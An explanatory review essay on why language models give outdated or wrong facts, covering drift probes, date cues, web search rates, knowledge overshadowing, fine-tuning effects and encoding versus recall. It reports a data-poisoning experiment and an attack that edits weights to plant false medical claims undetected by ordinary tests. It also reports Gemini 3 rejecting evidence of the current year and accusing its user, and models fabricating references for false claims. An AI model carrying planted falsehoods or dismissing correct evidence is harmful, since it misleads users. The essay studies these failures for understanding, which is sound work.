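The activations may reflect a forecast. Llama-2's training data ended in September 2022, before Pennsylvania elected Josh Shapiro, but anyone reading the news that year could learn that Tom Wolf's term was about to end and that he couldn't run again. That is enough to make "Wolf" a doubtful answer for 2024, even without the election result.

The simplest version of this idea is that the probe detects how changeable a fact is. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) provides independent evidence that models carry such information. It compared changeable facts with fixed ones in six language models and consistently found differences in the models' confidence and internal representations.

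To test this explanation, Elbadry and colleagues built a score that uses no activations at all:

s = 1 − exp[−ρ(t_q − τ)]

Here ρ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff, and t_q is the year in the question. If a club used to change its coach every two years, a question about its coach two years after the cutoff scores 0.63. If a company changed its chair every ten years, a question about its chair two years after the cutoff scores 0.18. This formula reached an AUROC of 0.71, better than the average of any confidence-based method, while the drift probe reached 0.91 on the same questions. The formula can't rank the 8% of questions about facts with no recorded change before the cutoff, but the probe still reached 0.78 on them.

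So the probe picks up more than the average rate of change. The formula is a weak baseline, though, because it ignores how long the current holder has served, when the term ends, and whether anyone has announced a retirement. Text from before the change can include all of this. The probe also worked best where such text was plentiful, with an AUROC of 0.95 for the quarter of facts whose holders appeared most often near dates in Dolma, a large open text collection, and 0.78 for the quarter where they appeared least.

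The researchers' main evidence that the signal depends on the particular model comes from pairs of models with different cutoffs. When both models were asked the same questions about facts that changed between their cutoffs, the model with the earlier cutoff got the higher drift score in 97.5% to 99.8% of cases. The wording of the questions can't explain this difference, but it could come from a forecast of how likely each fact is to change. For example, the later model may have learned that a club's new coach has only just started, while the earlier model still associates the club with someone who has been there for years. The difference could also come from the probes, since each model had its own, trained on labels calculated from that model's cutoff.

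The probe probably estimates how likely an answer is to have expired, based on what the model learned about that fact, and the estimate probably depends in good part on how changeable the fact is. Sudden deaths would test this better, because earlier text seldom predicts them. Such an estimate would still be useful for deciding which answers to look up. In a simulation where a fifth of the answers could be checked against Wikidata, choosing them by drift score caught 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 49% for the formula and 45% for the model's uncertainty about the first token.

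### When the newer answer is stored but loses

Hossain and colleagues studied the other case, where both names are in the weights and the older one wins. They call it parametric temporal conflict and define it by two conditions. For a question q and a cue c that gives a date in the new holder's term:

P(old answer | q) > P(new answer | q)

P(new answer | q, c) ≫ P(old answer | q, c)

A model would meet both conditions if it favoured Adams when asked "Who is the director?" but strongly favoured Brandt when the question began "As of May 2026". The researchers also required the newer name to have a minimum probability under the dated question, equivalent to about 5% per token, to exclude cases where the model had barely learned that name.

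Researchers collected 8,746 changes of office between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, covering heads of state and government, chief executives, chairs and sports coaches. They tested four open base models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. When the question had no date, each model gave the older name a higher probability than the newer one in 53% to 54% of the records. Depending on the model, 28% to 66% of the records passed the minimum-probability test, and 4% to 10% of those were conflicts.

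Conflict therefore explains only a small part of the preference for older names. Llama 3.1 8B had the most conflicts, but only 596 among the roughly 4,700 records where the older name was more likely. In the other records, either the newer name was too unlikely even with a date, or the date didn't reverse the preference. The figure of 53% is also close to the 50% expected by chance. If a small model has learned almost nothing about a club's coaches, it may assign a higher probability to the older name because that name is more common in general.

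Putting a short date such as "In 2021:" before the question produced the newer name in 61% to 81% of the conflicts. A case counted as a conflict only if another dated wording, "As of 2021", had already favoured the newer name, so the figure mainly measures how well the effect carries over from one wording to another. In these models, an instruction to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact worked much less often than a date, in only 15% to 42% of cases, although people who want a current answer tend to ask for the "current" director.

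To find where in the network the date affects the answer, the researchers ran each question with and without it. They then copied the activations at the last token of the question, one layer at a time, from the dated run into the undated one. At the best layer, this switched the preference to the newer name in 72% to 85% of cases, and several neighbouring layers in the upper part of the network did nearly as well. For Mistral and Llama, the best layer was among the last few. The dated run's answer may be largely determined by that point, so copying the activations may just transfer the answer. In that case, the experiment doesn't show where the model's preference for the older name arises.

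The researchers also calculated the average change a date causes in the activations and added it to undated runs. This switched 29% to 62% of the conflicts, while a random change of the same size switched 18% to 31%. The difference was large for the 7-billion-weight Qwen model (62% against 18%) but small for Mistral (29% against 24%), so the evidence for a specific "date" direction is much stronger in some models than in others.

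All these figures compare the probabilities of two supplied names. When Hossain and colleagues let the models write freely, the output often contained no name at all, and none of the methods consistently produced the newer name. These were base models, so it is hard to say how often a finished assistant would give an outdated answer for this reason.

Models most likely give older names because training text mentions them more often. This fits what Cheng and colleagues found about old web copies, as well as the earlier finding that models recall a fact better the more often it appears in training. Hossain and colleagues tested this explanation only indirectly. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021, which left little time for text about the new holders to accumulate.

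They also found that Mistral and Llama shared 193 conflicts while the two Qwen models shared only 38, and they suggest that the age of the training data matters more than the model family. But the smaller Qwen model had only 101 conflicts in total. As a share of the conflicts in whichever model of each pair had fewer, the overlap is about 40% for Mistral and Llama and 38% for the Qwen models, so this comparison gives little support to either explanation.

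### Why one probe worked and the other failed

Hossain and colleagues also trained a probe to identify conflicts from the model's activations before it answered. The probe's AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.66, even though the drift probe had worked on models of similar size.

The results are compatible because the probes had different tasks. The drift probe had to separate facts that had changed since the cutoff from facts that hadn't, so information about changeability helped a lot. All 8,746 of Hossain and colleagues' records involve a change of office-holder. Their probe had to find the few in which the tested model had learned both names, preferred the older one, and would switch if given a date. A football club can change its coach every year without the model having such a conflict, so changeability doesn't separate these few records from the rest.

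The conflict probe also had fewer examples to train on. Conflicts made up only 2% to 7% of the test questions, and the training sets contained between 123 and 399 of them. The conflict probe used activations from the end of the question, before the model began to answer, while the drift probe used activations from the start of the answer, when the model was already producing a name. This timing may explain some of the difference in their results.

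### Do models have the right date?

The models in these two studies had at most 9 billion weights. The methods also need access to activations, which companies don't offer for their leading closed models. Outsiders can still test whether a model uses the right date and whether it searches when it should.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured the year that open models assume in two ways. One was to ask. The other used grammar: after "In 1960 there" a model should continue with "was", and after "In 2040 there" with "will". The first year for which present and future verbs become more likely than past ones is the model's implied current year. Across 13 base models, this year was on average 0.85 years away from the training cutoff.

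The perplexity method from *Dated Data* was off by 2.71 years on average for the same models, but it measures something different from the verb test. It finds the typical age of the Wikipedia text in the training data, while the verb test gives a date closer to when the data ends.

Stating a year in the prompt changed models' answers to what year it was in 94.6% of tests, but changed the year implied by their verbs in only 1.7%. A model can therefore repeat today's date correctly and still behave in other ways as if it were an earlier year. The dates in Hossain and colleagues' questions did change which names models chose, so the effect of a date seems to depend on what the model has to produce.

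Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* describes how, in November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before its release and it insisted that the year was still 2024. When he showed it news articles and screenshots as evidence, it accused him of trying to trick it. According to dig.watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model had no internet connection at first, and it accepted the date once it could look up current information. This is one conversation, but it shows that even a leading model could treat its training period as the present and reject evidence that it was wrong.

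Web search doesn't fully solve the problem. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) tested eight leading models with web access over six days in January 2026, and the best two averaged only 46% accuracy. They often relied on the short previews in search results instead of opening an authoritative page. An instruction to trust the current timestamp over dates in the retrieved pages raised accuracy on one group of questions to 40.4%. Newer models may well do better.

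### Do models search when they need to?

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave five commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025 and 200 general-knowledge questions. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast used search on at least 90% of the news questions and on only 2 of the 200 general ones. Mistral Small used search on about 20% of the news questions and answered nearly all of those correctly. On many of the others, it chose "not enough information" without searching.

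The good results depended partly on how the questions were worded. More than half of the news questions contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent". Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored models from −1 to 1, adding points for searching and then answering correctly and subtracting points for most failures to search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a time cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on those without one. The question about the museum's director has no time cue. It is probably also harder because the model already has an earlier answer to it, unlike a question about one day's gold price.

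Models also differ in how readily they search the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 real user prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Part of the difference comes from the instructions companies give their models. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions of GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478, still far more than GPT-5.3-chat's 140.

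Amani and colleagues took the prompts on which each model had chosen to search, generated answers with search turned off as well, and had a language model grade both versions for factuality on a scale up to 5. With search, the average score rose from 2.81 to 3.50 for GPT-5.3-chat, from 3.30 to 3.81 for Grok and from 2.50 to 3.13 for DeepSeek, but fell slightly for Claude, from 3.41 to 3.29. The prompts covered all kinds of requests, so these figures don't measure search's effect on outdated answers alone.

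Most everyday answers involve no web search. Amani and colleagues also analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Across the whole collection, only about 3% to 6% of replies used web search, depending on the service, though the share has been rising.

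## Why is stored knowledge sometimes wrong rather than outdated?

In museum answer (e), the model gives a founding year that was never right. Most pages about the museum in its training text may give the wrong year. The right year may be there too, but the model may connect the museum more strongly with the founding year of a larger one in the same city. Or the model may have given the right year after pretraining and lost it when its developer trained it on new material. Removing false pages from the training text would help only if the model copied the error from them.

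### Falsehoods in the training text

Pretraining works the same way whether the text is true or false. If many web pages warn that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a model that repeats the warning has learned correctly from those pages. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models generally did worst, probably because they had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly.

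Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, reused these questions in a different test. They asked 14 models for scientific references supporting a wrong answer to each question, and did the same for about 960 other false claims, mostly from biology and medicine. The right response was to decline, which GPT-4 did for 52% of the claims, GPT-3.5 for 33% and the open model OLMo 7B for 5%. When GPT-4 did list references, a third of the titles were missing from the Semantic Scholar index. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The test also measures whether a model goes along with a user's false claim, so the scores aren't comparable with the original ones.

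Someone can also plant falsehoods in training text on purpose, which researchers call data poisoning. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review for health systems, describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues (2025) in which a model became more likely to generate medically harmful text when medical misinformation made up 0.001% of its training tokens. For a model trained on a trillion tokens, that would be ten million tokens, the length of several dozen novels, and it could be a large share of the text about one drug or vaccine. According to the review, it is impractical for experts to screen so much text.

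Ordinary tests may not reveal that a model has learned false claims. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers changed 1.1% of a model's weights to insert false biomedical claims, and tested the method on 1,025 of these claims. The model repeated them but did as well as before on other biomedical tasks. Because the researchers edited the weights directly, the experiment doesn't show how easily a web page could have the same effect.

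### Tracing errors to the training text

To find out which errors a model copied, one has to search its training text. Ravichander and colleagues did this for some of the errors in HALoGEN, which covers nine tasks and about 150,000 responses. They distinguished three types:

- Type A: the training text contained the correct fact, but the model still got it wrong.
- Type B: the training text contained the false claim, or a claim that became false outside its original setting.
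- Type C: the training text contained neither, and the model over-generalised from other material.

A model can give a wrong answer even when its training text contains the correct fact, because that text may also contain false claims. News articles place Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii and conspiracy websites place it in Kenya, so a model trained on both could answer "Kenya".

Type B was common in programming. The models wrote Python programs to answer questions from the website Stack Overflow, and software checked each package the programs imported against the official Python index. The share of packages missing from the index that appeared in the text collections the researchers searched ranged from 38% for OLMo (28 of 73) to 72% for Llama 3 70B (21 of 29).

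These figures probably overstate how many falsehoods the models had learned. When Ravichander and colleagues looked up five packages per model, some were local files in a project, some were functions inside another package, and some had a different name in the index. One item on their list, `rest_framework`, is the import name of a real package that the index lists as `djangorestframework`, so the import works if the package is installed. Others, such as `your_module`, are placeholders for the user to replace.

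Questions about US senators produced mostly type A errors. Each question asked whether any senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the correct answer was always no. The models often named a senator anyway. For the Llama models, the text the researchers searched often included a Wikipedia article that gave that senator's real college.

Ravichander and colleagues also asked about famous meetings between people who could never have met, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. They examined 100 invented meetings from each of three models. The two names seldom appeared in the same document, so the models had probably not copied the story. The researchers counted an error as type A if the text gave both people's dates of birth and death. This standard is looser than the one for the senators, because the model would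 have had to work out from the dates that the meeting was impossible.

In a fourth task, models rewrote difficult passages in simpler language. Of 49 errors with a checkable term, 65.3% used a term that also occurred in the training text. This is weak evidence about the cause, since most words occur somewhere in a collection of text that large.

Of the models whose errors the researchers traced, only OLMo has public training data, so they searched C4, a collection of web text, for the Llama models and OpenWebText for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The search could also miss a fact that was worded differently or that followed from several sentences together. Even an exact match doesn't prove that a page caused an error. To show that, the researchers would have to retrain the model without the page.

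*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) studies six of HALoGEN's domains by looking for fragments of a prompt that the model associates with the false output. These associations could explain some type A errors, because a fragment may be more strongly associated with a wrong answer than the full question is with the right one.

### When common associations crowd out rare ones

When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, one model named Kim Jong Un. The answer fits "North Korea" but not "singer". *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li et al., 2024) coined the term "knowledge overshadowing" for cases like this, where one condition in a question outweighs another.

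Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, measured the effect without any false text by training models from scratch on artificial sentences of randomly chosen tokens. The sentences came in pairs of patterns that shared most of their tokens, much as "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day" share "Happy", and one pattern appeared more often than the other. Overshadowing would make a model complete the rarer pattern with the ending of the more common one, such as continuing "Happy Groundhog" with "Year".

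If X is the shared part, a and b are the common and rare cues, and Y is the ending that belongs with the common cue, the relative hallucination rate is

R = P(Y | X, b) / P(Y | X, a).

The numerator is how often the common ending wrongly follows the rare cue, and the denominator is how often it rightly follows its own. Zhang and colleagues varied the popularity ratio P, the number of common sentences divided by the number of rare ones, from 2 to 100. They also varied the length ratio L, which is the length of the shared part plus the rare cue, divided by the length of the rare cue alone. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the cue "singer" is one word out of seven, so L is 7. The rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each ratio:

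R = α log(P / P₀)

Here α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. The formulas for L and for model size have the same form with different constants. Because the formula is logarithmic, going from 5 common sentences per rare one to 10 adds as much to the rate as going from 50 to 100. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since a logarithm grows without limit and a probability can't exceed 1.

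The group then fine-tuned existing models on invented facts in ordinary English and predicted their error rates from the random-token experiments. On average, the predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate. But some of these tasks were quite crude. In one example, the training set placed five different events in Dubai and one in Istanbul, and the model tended to answer "Dubai" whatever the event, which looks much like a bias toward the most frequent answer.

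The rise in overshadowing with model size is surprising, because larger models recall obscure topics better. In HALoGEN, larger Llama models generally made fewer errors than smaller ones on tasks that called for an answer. The artificial sentences may exaggerate the problem, since the rare pattern differed from the common one by only a few tokens. Larger models in practical use have usually also trained on more text, which may offset any stronger tendency to overshadow.

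If overshadowing is the cause, the right answer should become easier to produce once the dominant association is weakened. Zhang and colleagues tested this by hiding one word of the question at a time. When hiding a word barely changed the model's predictions, they treated it as overshadowed and rescored the candidate answers:

score = log P(answer | full question) − log P(answer | question without the word)

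"Kim Jong Un" scores poorly by this measure because the name is likely even without "singer". The method raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on questions about dates from 41.4% to 65.0%, so the model was capable of producing at least some of the right answers it had missed.

The evidence from ordinary training text is more limited. Zhang and colleagues tested the language model OLMo and counted how often the relevant conditions occurred in its training collection, Dolma. When asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, OLMo mentioned Albert Einstein. The paper reports five examples, which all fit the pattern, but gives no overall error rate.

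*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on 2,925 questions about scientists and scored each scientist's fame from the length, page views and external links of their Wikipedia page. In every setting, models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was more famous than the right one, although one might expect the more famous person to displace the less famous one. The error rate for a GPT model at its high setting was 8.20% in those cases and 13.52% in the others. For a Claude model at its low setting, it was 17.40% and 34.19%. Errors were also rarer when at least one candidate was in the top 1% for fame, perhaps because a model has more information for telling well-known people apart.

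This is evidence against a simple preference for famous names, but not against overshadowing, which depends on how strongly a particular cue is tied to each name. Yann LeCun's general fame matters less than how often his name appears near "machine learning". *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) makes the same distinction and studies the relative strength of these ties, not just rarity. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that errors driven by associations occur mainly on popular subjects, so looking only at how obscure a topic is would miss them.

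A model can also confuse similar people. In one case in *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), the right answer was John le Carré, but the model named Ian Fleming, another British spy novelist, with an average probability of 0.995. Le Carré was still the fifth most likely candidate partway through the network but had dropped to 64th by the last layer.

### What happens when a model learns new facts later

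After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example questions and answers. Some of the answers contain facts the model hasn't learned. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) studied how training on such facts affects the model's existing knowledge.

The researchers first had to establish what the model, a base version of Google's PaLM 2, already knew. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, collecting one answer at temperature 0 and 16 at temperature 0.5 for each set. They used the resulting 170 answers to categorize the question.

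| Category | The model's answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right at temperature 0 | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right at temperature 0 | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Right only at the higher temperature | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
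| Unknown | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The researchers then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the Unknown ones. Up to that point, the Unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes, the model had learned the whole training set and its test accuracy had dropped, from 43.0% to 38.8% when half the examples were Unknown.

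The damage was most obvious when all the fine-tuning examples were Unknown. Accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions, which the model had answered reliably before fine-tuning, was still 95.6% at the early peak but fell to 55.8% by the end. When the model was fine-tuned only on MaybeKnown facts, overall accuracy fell only from 43.6% to 43.2%.

Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight-line formula to the results:

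accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown facts learned / all examples)

If half the examples are Unknown and the model learns all of them, the last term lowers its accuracy by about four percentage points. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation. The researchers also tested seven kinds of fact that were absent from fine-tuning and found a smaller penalty, with a coefficient of −3.0. Learning where places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. The researchers concluded that the model had probably learned a general habit of giving answers that its existing knowledge didn't support.

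Replacing the answers to the Unknown examples with "I don't know" kept accuracy from declining on the questions the model answered, where it stayed at 61.8%. But by the end the model answered only 55.6% of the questions, so it got about 34% of all questions right, compared with 38.8% under the original training.

### Interference or a habit of guessing?

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested the habit explanation against two others. One was that a model has limited capacity, so new facts push out old ones. The other was interference, where storing a fact about one thing changes what the model has stored about similar things.

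Fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it less accurate on facts it already knew, an effect reproduced in three open models from the Qwen and Llama families. In the main experiment, accuracy on known facts that weren't in the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

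Next the researchers taught the model which countries a set of invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", assembled from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. Its accuracy on real places dropped by 39 points with a million realistic names, but by at most 4 points with random labels, however many facts the researchers added. A shortage of capacity or a habit of answering without knowledge should have caused similar damage in both cases, because every invented fact was equally new to the model.

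Kaplan and colleagues also mixed random characters into some of the realistic names. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of the invented names were to those of real cities, where 1 means they point in the same direction. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on real places |
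|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two name parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One name part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

To explain the pattern, the paper treats the model's memory as a table that links each subject's internal representation, k, to a direction, u, for its answer. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score of any country y as an answer for Milan by

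η × ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ × ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩.

Here η is the size of the training step, ū is the average direction of the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets measure overlap. The middle factor is how strongly the training step pushes towards y. The last factor, how much of that push reaches Milan, is large for Bergadena and small for a random label. Thousands of such pushes can raise Greece's score above Italy's, especially if Italy's score was only slightly higher at first. Kaplan and colleagues use this simplified picture of a real network to predict which facts degrade more, but not by how much.

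A method called self-distillation provided further evidence for interference. The researchers kept a frozen copy of the lightly fine-tuned model and, as training continued, penalised the model for output probabilities that differed from the copy's. Forgetting fell from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Penalising changes to the weights didn't help, so the benefit probably didn't come just from changing the model less.

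Interference better explains why models lose known facts. It isn't clear why a habit of guessing would make a model forget that Milan is in Italy, since it could keep giving the answer it had. If the people and places in the 2024 experiments had overlapping representations, interference might also explain the damage to unrelated kinds of fact. Kaplan and colleagues' work with invented places doesn't test this directly.

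But these experiments don't rule out a habit of guessing on questions the model could never answer, because Kaplan and colleagues counted an error as a hallucination only if the model had answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. Other research points to such a habit. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Kang and colleagues (2024) found that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses it learned for unfamiliar training examples. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites Sun and colleagues (2025) for a related effect, in which newly learned answers become more likely even in irrelevant contexts. Either explanation fits that effect, since the new answer might spread through overlapping representations or the model might have a general tendency to repeat recent training.

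The damage was smaller in more ordinary assistant training. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses in which facts are incidental. Its accuracy on known facts ended only 2.6 points below where it started, though 7.4 points below the highest level reached in any run. With self-distillation, it ended 3.1 points above where it started. Some developers already choose training examples to try to avoid this problem. Gekhman and colleagues report that Llama 3's instruction training used examples that matched what the model had learned in pretraining.

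## When a model gets a fact wrong, is the fact missing or out of reach?

A model that gives the wrong founding year for the museum may never have learned the right one. It may also have the right year in its weights but fail to produce it in response to that question, as happened with some of the dates that Llama 2 missed. Researchers call storing a fact in the weights "encoding" and producing it in response to a question "recall". Fixing a missing fact takes more training text, a larger model or a document that states it, while a better question or more thinking may be enough to bring out a stored one.

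### The older view

Researchers used to attribute errors about obscure topics mainly to missing knowledge. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each quiz question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and over 55% when there were ten thousand.

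Rare questions might simply be harder, so the researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Its accuracy dropped most on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The document counts were rough, since only a third of the documents in a hand-checked sample contained enough information to answer the question. Extrapolating from the BLOOM models, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need a quadrillion weights to do well on rare facts. *CoLoTa* (2025) cites Mallen and colleagues (2023), who also concluded that models are worse at memorising facts about obscure subjects. But a wrong answer to a quiz question doesn't show whether the fact is missing or the model failed to recall it.

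The "reversal curse" also looked like a gap in what models learn. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), a model prompted with the description was no more likely to produce the right name than a random name. The training method affects this result. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, reached about 80% on a reversed task on which Llama scored 0%. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

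### Testing storage and recall separately

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested the two possibilities separately. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each linking two things, such as the Scottish band Love and Money and its bassist Bobby Paterson. They tested 13 models from OpenAI and Google, the newest from late 2025.

To test encoding, the researchers gave the model the beginning of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and had it continue the text. In a second version, the passage ended with a question about the bassist. To test knowledge, they removed the passage and asked four questions. Two asked in different words who the bassist was, and two asked which band Paterson had formed with three members of another group.

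The model answered each question q eight times, and another model graded the answers. The score for a question was

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers).

Partly correct answers and refusals to answer counted as neither right nor wrong. A model encodes a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on at least one of the two passage tasks. It knows the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on all four questions. The researchers always tested encoding without letting the model think, because a model that thinks might work out an answer it hasn't stored. They tested knowledge both with and without thinking, which gives five possible profiles for a fact.

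| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 56.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 17.6% | 31.6% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 6.8% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

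Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With thinking, these failures fell to 11% and 12%. The newer GPT-5.2 did somewhat worse than GPT-5 on both encoding and recall.

In the open Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the model with 1 billion weights to 23% in the one with 27 billion. Recall failures rose from 13% to 32%, because the larger model had stored many facts that it still couldn't produce reliably.

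Most rare facts were encoded too. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a difference of 5 points. Among the encoded facts, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a difference of 21 points.

Reverse questions were also harder to answer. GPT-5 answered the direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and the reverse questions for 74%. But when the researchers offered four possible answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models learn the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one.

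This doesn't overturn the earlier experiment. Berglund and colleagues controlled the training text, so their models saw each invented fact in only one order. Many of the Wikipedia facts probably appear on the web in both orders. A weak link may also be enough for a model to pick the right band from a list of four, but not to name it without the list.

### How much of the gap comes from the test?

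A model counts as encoding a fact if it succeeds on either of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it answers all four questions correctly. If a model passed each of these six tests 95% of the time and the results were independent, it would count as encoding 99.75% of the facts but knowing only 81%, even though it did equally well on every test.

Real results aren't independent, since a model that can answer one wording of a question can usually answer the other, so the published figures are a better guide to how much the strict rule matters. GPT-5 failed the direct questions for 17% of the facts it had encoded. When it also had to answer the reverse questions, and missing any of the four counted as a failure, the rate rose to about 35%. In the larger models, only 15% to 30% of the facts that counted as unknown involved failures in both directions. For most of the others, a user who asked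 in the right direction would usually have got the right answer.

The passages, which averaged 116 words, may also help the model infer answers it hasn't stored. For example, a passage about a Glasgow band formed in 1985 narrows down who its bassist might be. Calderon and colleagues used a language model to reject facts that were easy to guess from the passage. The smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passages didn't reveal most of the answers. But a larger model can draw better inferences from the same clues. Testing models on passages about events after their cutoff would show how often they infer answers this way.

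Wikipedia is also an easy test, because developers are likely to give it priority in training. Even its least-visited pages are probably better represented in training text than a small museum's website. An encoding rate of 95% on Wikipedia is therefore weak evidence about how well models encode facts from local newspapers or specialist journals. When models fabricate scholarly references, the real ones may often be missing from the weights.

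Models may also store some facts more weakly than others, with rare facts stored only weakly. A long passage from the original article might then bring out a rare fact that a short question doesn't. This would explain Calderon and colleagues' results for rare facts without a separate fault in recall, and it would fit Kandpal and colleagues' document counts. Scores on the encoding test are close to the maximum for both rare and popular facts, so the test can't show how much more strongly the popular ones are stored.

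### Answers that models have but don't give

Other studies have looked for stored answers without using the original passage. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three open models about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they collected 1,000 sampled answers and added the right one if it was missing. They then measured knowledge as

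K = share of (right answer, wrong answer) pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score.

The score could come from the model's output, such as the probability it gives to the answer, or from a probe. The probe ranked answers better than any of the output-based scores, by a relative 40% on average. This gap, called "hidden knowledge", ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9%, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. But the probe had learned from about 2,000 other questions what right answers look like in the activations, and the model itself may not be able to use the information the probe found there. Three of the researchers also worked on WikiProfile, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

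Two papers from other groups, both titled *On the Tip of the Tongue*, look at the start of a model's answer. In one of them, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) supplied the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. They tested 16 open models with up to 72 billion weights, using only answers of at least two tokens. The first token corrected between 40% and 50% of the errors in every model except the three weakest, where it corrected fewer. Starting with a random token lowered accuracy.

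But the first token could act as a hint. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without having known it. To test this, Sok and colleagues paired questions of the same type and gave each model every question twice, once with the first token of the correct answer and once with the first token of the partner question's answer. They matched the two tokens by the probability the model had assigned them, and used only questions where the correct token wasn't among the model's top candidates. The four models continued the correct token more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

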